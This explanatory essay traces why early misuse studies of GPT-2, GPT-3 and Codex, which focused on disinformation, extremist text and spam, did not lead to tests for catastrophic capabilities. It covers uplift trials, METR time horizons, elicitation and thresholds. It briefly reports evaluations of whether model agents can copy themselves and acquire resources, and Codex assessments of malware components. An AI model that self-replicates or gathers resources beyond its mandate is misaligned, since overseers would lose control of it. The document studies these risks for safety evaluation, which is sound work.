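# Why early studies of language model misuse did not become tests for catastrophic capabilities

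## Two kinds of test and the gap between them

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers who studied the misuse of language models mostly asked whether the models could write convincing fake news, propaganda, spam and abuse. Until 2022 and 2023, there was no organised testing of whether a model could help someone cause mass casualties or carry out a serious cyberattack, or could itself act beyond human control. The later tests did not grow out of the earlier studies, although OpenAI's models were central to both.

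A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. Developers train it on a large amount of text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. A user then supplies an opening, called the prompt, and the model continues it. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), its text could stay coherent for a page or more, with lapses such as fires burning under water. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that it could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Codex (2021) was a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public computer code. It solved 28.8% of the 164 short programming problems in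 *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) with a single try at each, while GPT-3 solved none.

### Believable text and useful help

Misuse studies examine how people could deliberately use an AI model to do harm. In these years they mostly examined content harm, which comes from what a text says or shows, such as disinformation, hate speech, spam and extremist propaganda. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it listed these malicious uses: misleading news articles, online impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing.

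A catastrophic capability test checks whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause mass casualties or comparable damage. Much of the literature calls this a "dangerous capability evaluation." *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

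To compare the two kinds of test, suppose a research team is worried about disease-related risks from a new model. For a misuse study, the team has the model write a news article about an outbreak that never happened. The team shows this article to 500 readers and a genuine one to 500 others, then asks both groups how credible their article was. If the scores are close, the model can produce believable disinformation about an outbreak.

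For a catastrophic capability test, the team recruits people with no laboratory training and asks them to carry out a safe stand-in for a dangerous procedure. Everyone gets a bench, supplies and a search engine, and half also get the model. The team then measures how far each group gets. The difference is the uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools already available.

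A model could score very well on credibility and still provide no uplift, so a high credibility score is very little evidence of uplift. A fake article only has to look right to someone who cannot check it, whereas a laboratory protocol has to be correct for the cells to survive.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

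If 6 novices in 100 finish the procedure with a search engine and 18 in 100 finish with both the search engine and the model, U is 3. A value of 1 means the model made no difference. If nobody finishes without the model and somebody does with it, the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that case as a warning in itself, because the model has enabled people to do something they could not do without it.

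Something close to the invented laboratory test now exists. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, working on tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 4 of the 77 people who had language models as well as the internet, and by 5 of the 76 who had the internet alone. The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, but with so few finishers the uncertainty range is 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial cannot rule out a moderate benefit from the models. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, which hints at such a benefit.

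The result was very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Both studies measured uplift in biology, but a reader who saw only one result would misjudge the danger. The choice of task explains much of the difference, and researchers need some basis for making that choice.

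### The four parts of a catastrophic capability test

It comes from a threat model, a step-by-step account of who could cause which harm, by what route, and what the AI model would add. In the invented example, the threat model might describe a person with money and a rented room, but no training, who wants to start an epidemic. The obstacle is hands-on laboratory skill, and the AI model would supply the troubleshooting that otherwise takes years at a bench to learn. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models, requires a threat model to define a dangerous capability at all, because the same ability matters differently to different people. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges. Such an explanation changes little for a lone novice but could help a state that already has the plant.

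The next part is a set of tasks that stand in for steps in the threat model, because testers can't carry out the real steps. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes two common ways to choose these tasks. One is to test a single skill that experts regard as the bottleneck, such as laboratory technique. This only works if the experts have picked the right bottleneck. The other is to simulate a long sequence of those steps from start to finish, with and without the model, as Hong and colleagues did.

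Some threat models involve no human novice and depend instead on autonomy, a model's ability to use tools to pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. To test for autonomy, METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, assembled tasks graded by how long they take a human. They range from questions that take a minute or two to jobs that take several weeks, such as finding a vulnerability in a network and writing a worm to exploit it. A later METR study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), turned this kind of grading into a standard measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 50% of the time.

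Results also depend on elicitation, the prompting, training and tools that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Without it, a low score may mean that the model is weak or that the tester didn't try very hard. METR's protocol includes a practical check, which is whether another team could rapidly and predictably get a better result. The gap between what a model can do and what people get from it can be large. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so those novices were leaving a good part of the models' ability unused.

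Elicitation also separates tests of capability, what a model can do, from tests of propensity, what it tends to do. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes capability tests as pushing a model to its limit and propensity tests as recording its default behaviour. Even a perfectly obedient model is dangerous if it has dangerous capabilities and takes orders from someone who wants to misuse them.

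The last part is a threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which a developer or government must act differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the thresholds in AI companies' published policies as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. METR's 2024 protocol gave one cautious example. If a model's horizon score was under an hour, METR thought it unlikely that keeping, using or releasing the model, or even building a version with four times the effective computing power, would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. METR was not ready to defend a complete scale matching scores to precautions. In the invented example, the team might write down beforehand that a U of 3 or more means no release without new safeguards. If it writes nothing down, people will judge whether a U of 1.4 is reassuring or alarming by whether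 they already want to release the model.

The early misuse studies had some of these parts. In 2019, one group of outside researchers retrained GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda, which amounts to elicitation, though they were still eliciting text.

### Chronology, 2019 to 2023

- 14 February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and, citing malicious uses, publishes only a much smaller version. It also urges governments to measure the progress of AI capabilities.
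- May 2019: OpenAI adopts staged release, which means publishing larger versions of a model one after another, with time between them to study the effects. A version with 345 million parameters comes out.
- August 2019: OpenAI releases a version with 774 million parameters and names four outside institutions that are studying disinformation, extremist use, bias and the detection of machine-written text.
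- 5 November 2019: The full GPT-2 comes out, as reported that day in The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI has seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".
- May 2020: OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper.
- July 2021: OpenAI publishes the Codex paper, which includes a short assessment of whether the model helps people write malware.
- 2022: ARC Evals, the team that later becomes METR, begins work inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. 2023 is its first full year.
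- 14 March 2023: OpenAI publishes its technical report on GPT-4 and the developer Anthropic releases its model Claude, both of which Willison (2023) logged that day. ARC Evals had already tested both models for the ability to spread copies of themselves.
- May 2023: Shevlane and colleagues publish the case for testing models for extreme risks.
- September 2023: ARC Evals announces on the 19th that it will become independent. On the 26th it describes Responsible Scaling Policies, under which a company ties its precautions to what its models can do.
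- December 2023: ARC Evals takes the name METR. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, report on whether language models equipped with tools can acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles.

### What needs explaining

Catastrophic capability tests did not grow out of the misuse studies, though it seems they could have. By the end of 2019, OpenAI had a model it was nervous about, outside partners with access to it, and a practice of holding back release while those partners worked. The people involved were also familiar with one another's concerns. Jack Clark helped write the GPT-2 announcement and, four years later, the paper by Shevlane and colleagues. Elizabeth Barnes is an author of both the Codex paper and METR's December 2023 report. Yet four years passed between the GPT-2 announcement and the publication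 of the first results on GPT-4.

The question has three readings, and an answer to one may be no answer to the others.

- Why did nobody try? This is the natural reading for biological weapons, and for most other routes to mass casualties. An answer has to explain an absence: why the idea did not come up, or came up and went no further.
- Why did the tests that people did try lead to no lasting programme? Codex is the case to explain. Chen and colleagues tested it and judged that it did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". They expected stronger models to change that, and asked for continued study. Here somebody had the idea, the access and a result, so what needs explaining is the lack of a sequel.
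- Was it a mistake at all? If a model cannot reliably keep fire out of water, a trial of its value to a would-be poisoner looks like an expensive way to learn nothing, and waiting was reasonable.

An obvious weakness in the case for waiting is that these tests are slow. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and developers had released newer models by then. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that large studies with human subjects can take months, while models change from week to week. If researchers start building tests only when models become dangerous, they will therefore get their first results some time afterwards. Early tests that found nothing would also have helped later testers see a trend. Whether such tests would have been worth the money in 2019 depends on how far off the danger looked then, and on how much of the method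 would have carried over to much stronger models.

There are five proposed explanations for why testing for catastrophic capabilities did not start earlier. According to each, the delay was partly due to the absence of a particular condition.

- The models were too weak for such a test to find anything.
- Nobody had worked out a path from a language model to a catastrophe, or set a threshold that would have made a result matter.
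- The people doing the work had incentives to study other things.
- Governments did not ask for such tests.
- The prevailing idea of misuse had a human wrongdoer built into it, and so left out whatever a model might do by its own actions.

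## What the misuse studies of 2019 to 2021 measured

All five explanations rest on the assumption that the early misuse studies would have missed a catastrophic capability even if a model had one. Whether this is right depends on what the researchers scored. Apart from a short look at malware in the Codex paper, they nearly always scored either a text, such as on whether it sounded like jihadist propaganda, or a reader's reaction to a text, such as whether an article seemed credible.

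### OpenAI's list and the people it watched

Every malicious use of GPT-2 on OpenAI's February 2019 list does harm when somebody reads the text. OpenAI left room for applications it could not yet anticipate, but the danger it described was that fake content would become cheaper to make and disinformation campaigns cheaper to run. The announcement mentioned biotechnology, along with cybersecurity, as a field that had long debated responsible publication, not as something GPT-2 might help people misuse. OpenAI wanted AI researchers to start the same debate.

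A longer analysis followed in November, with the full model. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, sorted potential attackers into three tiers by skill and resources:

- People with little skill and few resources, who may have an ideology or may simply be curious. The example was the internet trolls who fed offensive phrases to Microsoft's chatbot Tay until it posted offensive messages of its own.
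- People with moderate programming skills who can build a malicious product, such as a bot that fills forums with spam or fake news.
- "Advanced persistent threats", the security industry's name for highly skilled and well-funded groups, often with a state behind them, that pursue a long-term agenda.

The tiers describe in some detail who might attack, but add little about what the attackers might do. OpenAI wrote that it could not devote significant resources to fighting state-backed groups and pointed instead to its work with outside partners, who were studying fake news and extremist propaganda. The analysis therefore treated the attackers best able to cause mass casualties as unusually capable propagandists.

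OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, to see whether anyone was interested in misusing GPT-2. It found some discussion of misuse, which it attributed to press coverage of the announcement and which had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning, and nobody seemed to be writing code for spam or phishing. OpenAI concluded that the threat from less skilled attackers was less immediate than it had thought.

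This kind of monitoring measures people's interest in misusing a model. It can show that nobody on a forum is building a spam tool, but not how much the model would help somebody who tried. It also works worst on the most capable attackers, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but they had no good way to see the results.

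### Cornell's readers

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch studied whether people believed news stories that GPT-2 had written. In their first experiment, GPT-2 continued a real New York Times article from its opening one or two paragraphs. They generated 20 continuations with each of three model sizes and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version (which OpenAI first described as having 345 million) credible about 66% of the time. They found stories from the two larger versions credible around 75% of the time, statistically similar to the real article. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that, in one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible and 83% judged the real ones credible.

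The earlier study used samples picked by hand because people running a disinformation campaign would also pick the best ones, but this hid much of the difference between the models. For the follow-up in October 2019, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar text, and no human chose among the results. Kreps and McCain then recruited 200 people per model through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4.

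The researchers added up the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10. Three ratings of 1 to 4 add up to between 3 and 12, so the simplest way to do this is to subtract 2:

credibility = believability + accuracy + clarity − 2

A reader who found a story very believable (4), not very accurate (2) and fairly clear (3) would give it a 7. The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the full 1.5-billion model. A score of 6.91 corresponds to an average of just under 3 out of 4 per question. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, although 19 of 200 readers gave the full model perfect marks, compared with 14 for the next largest.

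The readers' comments explain some of this. One complained that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting "2 long and bitter nuclear wars". Others noticed contradictions or missing sources. Some suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author. Many of those who noticed mistakes explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. According to Solaiman and colleagues, accuracy ratings differed more between model sizes than the other two ratings did, but believability mattered more to readers.

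News readers forgave inaccuracy more readily than any other flaw, but a laboratory protocol depends on accuracy. Even the accuracy rating recorded only readers' impressions, since the survey did not require them to check anything. A model could have become much more reliable about chemistry or network security without any change in its credibility score.

The Cornell researchers went on to study effects. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reported three experiments on GPT-2 and foreign policy news. People were largely unable to tell the machine's text from a human's, and their party loyalties affected how credible they found a story, but reading the text did little to change their views on policy. Credibility was therefore an uncertain guide to harm even within disinformation, the subject for which the researchers had designed the measure. This doesn't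 show that the texts were harmless. In an article for Brookings, the Cornell researchers pointed out that the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that spread misinformation around the 2016 American election, was trying to deepen people's existing attitudes rather than change them.

### Middlebury's extremist models

At the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie tried to turn GPT-2 into a writer of extremist propaganda. They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller collection of texts. They assembled four collections and made one model from each:

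- manifestos by white supremacist attackers, including Dylann Roof and Anders Breivik
- speeches by Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then the leader of the Islamic State
- anarchist writings, including 22 issues of the magazine Green Anarchy
- Marxist-Leninist works, from Lenin and Mao to Peru's Shining Path.

The researchers gave all four models the same opening, "The greatest danger facing the world today is". After a model continued it, they used the last sentence of its output as the next prompt. They did this three times and joined the four pieces into one text, collecting about 50 texts from each model.

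Ideology has no obvious unit of measurement, so the team used indirect measures. They identified each model's most distinctive words, meaning those common in its output and rare in the other models' output. They also had a clustering program sort the texts by topic to see whether the ideologies separated, and they mostly did. The models quickly picked up the vocabulary and arguments of their sources, with a few lapses. One text from the white supremacist model called for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because Breivik's manifesto set out his opponents' arguments to refute them.

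The fine-tuning made the output more consistent, but a manifesto can be entirely consistent without containing anything that would help someone carry out an attack.

The rest of the GPT-2 work dealt with detection. Solaiman and colleagues trained a classifier that recognised text from the full model with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI thought this was too low to rely on without other evidence.

Researchers outside the partnerships were asking similar questions. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built GROVER, a model for writing and detecting fake news, and found that its articles could be more plausible than human-written propaganda. Another group, whose work Solaiman and colleagues reviewed, trained the smallest GPT-2 to write convincing fake reviews for Yelp and Amazon.

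In a passage on future trends, Solaiman and colleagues came very close to the idea of uplift. They suggested that one way to compare two models' potential for misuse was to look at how much time and expertise it takes to produce a given amount of text of a certain quality with and without each model. The later uplift trials used roughly this design, with a working laboratory protocol in place of the text. The idea of comparing people with and without a model was therefore available in 2019, but Solaiman and colleagues proposed it only for text, and the Cornell and Middlebury studies did not make that comparison even for propaganda.

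### Better text from GPT-3

The misuse section of the 2020 GPT-3 paper covers any socially harmful activity "that relies on generating text". Its examples are misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and pretexting, which means inventing a story to get information out of someone. The reasoning was that the potential for misuse rises with the quality of the text, because many of these activities need people who can write well, and a model that writes well removes that obstacle.

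OpenAI tested whether people could tell news articles written by its models from articles written by humans. It took 25 headlines from a news website and had models of different sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. Around 80 Americans per model then judged whether each article they saw came from a person or a machine. They were right 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model and 52% of the time for GPT-3, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy for GPT-3 was also 52% when the articles were about 500 words long. The GPT-3 paper described the model's ability to write several paragraphs that people find hard to tell from human writing as a concerning milestone.

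The threat analysis followed the GPT-2 report closely. OpenAI had kept watching forums and found fewer experiments than in 2019 and no successful deployments. The professional threat analysts it consulted saw no discernible change in the operations of state-backed groups. One reason, according to the paper, was that the models were still too erratic. If a disinformation bot writes nonsense 1% of the time, a person still has to read everything it produces, which limits how far the operation can grow.

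In all the paper's examples of misuse that "relies on generating text", the text goes to someone other than the person using the model, such as a voter, a customer, a court or a teacher, and it succeeds if that person accepts it. Read literally, the phrase could also cover instructions for making a poison or the code of a computer worm. But the reader of poison instructions is the would-be attacker, so asking 80 members of the public whether a human wrote them would not be a useful test.

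Two outside studies of GPT-3 examined particular kinds of content more closely. In one, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020), the Middlebury centre returned to extremism. The researchers had spent 10 to 12 hours fine-tuning GPT-2 on a modest rented machine, whereas GPT-3 needed only a few lines of prompt. GPT-3 gave mostly factual answers to neutral questions about the QAnon conspiracy theory, but answered as a believer when the prompt included three examples of conspiratorial answers. It could also extend threads from a neo-Nazi forum in several voices and write manifestos in the style of particular mass shooters. To limit cherry-picking, the researchers took their examples from the first or second attempt at each prompt.

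"The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models" assessed GPT-3's output for ideological consistency, accuracy and credibility, and for features that earlier research had linked to radicalisation, such as whether a text strengthens a group's identity. It concluded that, without safeguards, extremists would probably succeed in using such a model with little experimentation. The researchers judged the texts themselves; they recommended a survey to find out whether such texts would convince anyone, but did not run one. They also noted that real manifestos instruct readers on anything from making weapons to philosophy. The study tested whether GPT-3 could imitate the beliefs and style of a manifesto, but not whether it could give weapons instructions that worked.

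Propaganda can contribute to killing on a large scale, so content harm and catastrophe should not be separated too sharply. McGuffie and Newhouse cared about content because it might lead to violence, but they acknowledged that researchers had not been able to determine how much online material contributes to terrorist attacks. Estimating deaths from a score for ideological consistency would therefore take several uncertain steps.

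*Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covered disinformation more broadly. It divided a campaign into six tasks, including producing many short messages on one theme, rewriting news stories with a new slant, inventing conspiracy theories and changing people's minds. GPT-3 was best at the short messages, where it needed little human help. On the harder tasks it did better when a person wrote the prompts and chose among the results.

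To study persuasion, CSET measured opinions directly in a survey of 1,171 Americans, IFLScience reported. After people read five short messages against sanctions on China, written by GPT-3 and selected by humans, the share opposed to sanctions doubled. This looks like the opposite of the Cornell result, but the stronger model, the human selection, or the use of several messages per respondent may account for the difference. Stanford HAI (2024) described a later experiment with 8,221 Americans that compared GPT-3's articles with six pieces of real covert propaganda on the same topics. GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive.

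CSET's survey came closer to measuring harm than a credibility score could, because changing what people believe is a real effect in the world. CSET regarded its results as a low estimate, since a foreign government would have more resources and fewer scruples. It also considered whether a model could do the whole job alone. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted its conclusion that no existing autonomous system could replace the entire Internet Research Agency. That question concerned large-scale automation, but the work to be automated was still influencing readers.

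### The misuse that OpenAI met in practice

OpenAI started giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, through an interface that sent their prompts to a model on OpenAI's own systems. This let its staff watch for misuse directly instead of looking for hints of it on forums. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for purposes that went well beyond disinformation, including spam for dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies. OpenAI had originally designed its rules and detection systems for the misuse it expected, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex.

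OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger. The Cornell surveys and the test in the GPT-3 paper, however, had both used news articles.

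This is good evidence that the original focus on influence operations was too narrow, even as a guide to content harm. Detection systems tend to find what their designers are looking for, but these found a lot that their designers had not expected. Spam had been on OpenAI's list since February 2019, though, so the mistake was mostly one of emphasis. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Jack Clark looks back on the GPT-2 decision. Clark thought timing was the hard part, since people can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of predicting when.

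The 2022 account doesn't show that disinformation was rare, since OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected and gave no breakdown by type. A state-backed group is likely to hide its purpose better than someone selling fake cures, or to use a different model.

The account is even weaker evidence about catastrophic capabilities. A record of detected misuse consists mostly of what people do often, and attempts to get help with a biological weapon would be very rare. If the examples include no such attempt, perhaps nobody made one, or perhaps OpenAI had no way to recognise it. Either way, the examples don't show how much help the model would have given.

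OpenAI concluded that existing tests were a poor match for the misuse it was seeing, and it developed new measures of toxicity and new classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. These tools can detect a racist roleplay, but they don't test whether a set of technical instructions would work.

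## How capable the models were

A credibility score could not have revealed a dangerous ability, but perhaps GPT-2, GPT-3 and Codex had no dangerous ability to reveal. This is the simplest explanation for the delay. Laid out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. To help cause a catastrophe, a model needs either technical competence or the ability to carry out a long chain of actions.
2. The models of 2019 to 2021 had neither.
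3. Researchers could see this from ordinary use of the models.
4. Testing them for catastrophic capabilities would therefore have been a waste of effort.

The argument is strongest for GPT-2 and gets weaker with each later model, because the models became more competent and their remaining weaknesses became harder to see at a glance.

### How much competence misuse requires

Most routes to mass casualties involve technical work that easily goes wrong. Someone with no training who follows a well-written but mistaken protocol will probably waste months, and may hurt only themselves. A model acting without a human also has to get many steps right in a row. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and nothing corrects the failures, a 50-step task succeeds about once in 200 attempts.

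An expert needs less help than a novice, because a trained chemist or programmer can often tell a good answer from a bad one and may be stuck on only one step. A model that is right one time in twenty could save an expert some time if answers are quick to check. A narrow program can matter too. In 2022, researchers found that MegaSyn, a program for designing drugs, proposed toxic molecules. So the claim about competence holds for novices and for models acting alone, but it understates how much a weak model might help an expert.

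### Technical questions

OpenAI reported in February 2019 that GPT-2 usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample. About half of its samples were reasonable on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but it could perform poorly on "highly technical or esoteric" content. This is unsurprising, because its training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and few of those pages probably covered laboratory technique.

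GPT-3 was more uneven. According to the GPT-3 paper, when the prompt included some examples, the model answered 71% of the questions in a large trivia collection. It added two-digit numbers almost without error but got fewer than one in ten five-digit sums right. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, where guessing would score 50%.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) tested several models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-3 averaged about 44%, with 69% on American foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry.

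Anyone worried about chemical weapons could have read in September 2020 that GPT-3 scored 26% on college chemistry, no better than chance. This supports the claims that the models were weak and that researchers could see it. But they saw it because somebody had run a test. GPT-3's prose about chemistry would have suggested that it knew much more.

### Two seconds and 27 hours

Examination questions show little about long chains of action. The best evidence on those is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated for models going back to GPT-2. They timed skilled people on 170 tasks, most of them in software, and had each model attempt every task about eight times. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

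P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a skilled human takes, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the difference is zero and σ gives one half, so h is the length of task that the model completes half the time.

If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the odds of success are h divided by t. A model with a horizon of 9 seconds would then have odds of 9 to 3,600, or 1 to 400, on a task that takes a human an hour.

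METR's existing tasks were too long for the oldest models, since even the shortest took a person about a minute. Kwa and colleagues therefore wrote 66 one-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. In one, the model has to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and one of the files is called credentials.txt.

On this combined set, Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2's time horizon at 2 seconds. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3, so the researchers tested davinci-002, a replacement that OpenAI advertises as equivalent. *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's data, lists 2.4 seconds for GPT-2 and 8.9 seconds for davinci-002.

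By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Since 27 hours is 97,200 seconds, the number of doublings in between is:

- from GPT-2: log₂(97,200 ÷ 2.4) ≈ 15.3
- from GPT-3: log₂(97,200 ÷ 8.9) ≈ 13.4

Counting from GPT-2's announcement, this is about one doubling every six months for almost eight years.

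The comparison is rough because METR used different tasks for GPT-2 and for recent models. GPT-2's estimate comes from questions that take people seconds to answer. Many are multiple-choice, and a model can get a quarter of those right by guessing. The 2026 set contains tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

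METR has not run GPT-2 or GPT-3 on the enlarged set of 228 tasks it introduced in January 2026, because the way these models work would have required significant changes to the test software (METR, 2026). The same revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. A fall of 57% is a little more than one halving, so a change of tasks can easily shift the number of doublings between GPT-3 and the models of 2026 by one. An error of a factor of ten would shift it by 3.3. In either case, the gap would still be at least ten doublings.

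A more serious limit is that the tasks cover few subjects. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR found different horizons in other domains. Time horizons also measure what a model can do without a human partner, so they are strong evidence that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not carry out a long attack on their own. They are much weaker evidence about whether GPT-3 could have given a person one useful piece of technical advice. The chemistry score is more relevant to that question.

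### Abilities that nobody had learned to draw out

All these scores may understate what the models could do. A model can fail a test because testers don't know how to elicit the ability it measures, and testers in 2026 rely on elicitation methods that researchers developed mostly after GPT-3 came out.

The original GPT-3 only continued its prompt. If a user typed a question, the most likely continuation might be an answer, or it might be four more questions, as in a list of homework exercises. Instruction tuning deals with this by training the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, often combined with human ratings. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that people preferred the answers of an instruction-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. It was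 much easier to get a useful answer out of the smaller model, even though it did not have more knowledge than the larger one.

Step-by-step reasoning also made models more accurate. A model does badly on problems with several steps if it has to answer immediately, but writing out the steps lets it use each result in the next. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google showed that models would do this when the prompt included worked solutions. Kojima, Gu and colleagues then found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that the phrase "Let's think step by step" was enough on its own. It raised accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

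This gain is very large, but it was achieved with an instruction-tuned model from 2022 that Kwa and colleagues count as GPT-3.5. Wei and colleagues found that writing out the steps helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, so it would not have helped GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion.

Models began using tools at about the same time. In December 2021, OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to search the web. In October 2022, the ReAct method had models alternate between reasoning and taking actions, such as running a command and reading the result. METR later built its test software on the same idea.

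A test by Kwa and colleagues provides a partial check on how much ability the lack of tools had hidden. They gave the model standing in for GPT-3 a command line, Python, and software that returned the results of its actions to it. The model scored zero on every task of a minute or more. In one run, it could not write its commands in the required format even after a reminder that spelled the format out. They assumed a score of zero for GPT-2, which could not take in enough text at once to use the software.

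METR had designed the software with later models in mind, and Kwa and colleagues did no extra training, so this was not a thorough attempt to get the most out of GPT-3. *AI Doubling Rate* lists a horizon of 36.3 seconds for GPT-3.5, which gives some idea of what training could have added. If GPT-3.5 were only GPT-3 with better training and prompting, an assumption generous to the objection, those improvements would have doubled the horizon about twice, and it would still be well under a minute.

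Researchers therefore missed some of GPT-3's ability because they lacked methods for drawing it out. They may have missed a good deal on problems that take several steps of reasoning, but nothing close to what a long attack requires. They probably missed very little of GPT-2's ability.

### Codex

Codex is harder to dismiss as incapable. Chen and colleagues scored each program by running it against automatic checks, so it had to work to pass. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one try per problem and 70.2% with 100. A version trained further on short, correct programs solved 37.7% with one try and 77.5% with 100.

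Repeated tries help so much because small chances add up. One example problem in the paper was so hard for Codex that a single try succeeded with probability 0.005. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^100 ≈ 0.39

The user still has to recognise the working answer among the failures. The more highly trained version solved 77.5% of the problems when automatic checks chose the answer, but only 44.5% when the researchers took the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability. Unreliable help is much more useful in cybersecurity than in biology, because a programmer can test a piece of code in seconds, while a novice in a laboratory cannot try 100 protocols.

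Codex also shows how quickly a test result can go out of date. A plain GPT model of the same size solved none of the problems. Chen and colleagues had expected starting from a trained GPT model to help, but it gave no better final results than starting from scratch. Codex's skill came mostly from the new data, 159 gigabytes of public Python code. Even the most careful elicitation of GPT-3 in May 2020 would have found that it programmed very poorly, but 14 months later OpenAI had a model that programmed fairly well.

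By then nobody could tell from ordinary use whether the model would help a computer criminal, so OpenAI tested it. The security work in the paper by Chen and colleagues covered four main questions, in addition to experiments on whether buggy prompts led Codex to write buggier code and how often it chose insecure encryption settings.

- Could Codex write malicious programs? It was poor at producing complete ones, but could write components that somebody might build into one.
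- Could it find weaknesses in other people's software? OpenAI compared it with static analysis tools, which scan a program's code for known patterns of error without running it. Codex did worse than even rudimentary tools of this kind, and the researchers met no case in which it gave a better or faster result.
- Would it recommend unsafe add-on software to programmers? It rarely did, although it would complete a misspelled name that an attacker had used for a harmful package.
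- Could it write the deceptive messages used in phishing? It had no advantage over ordinary language models.

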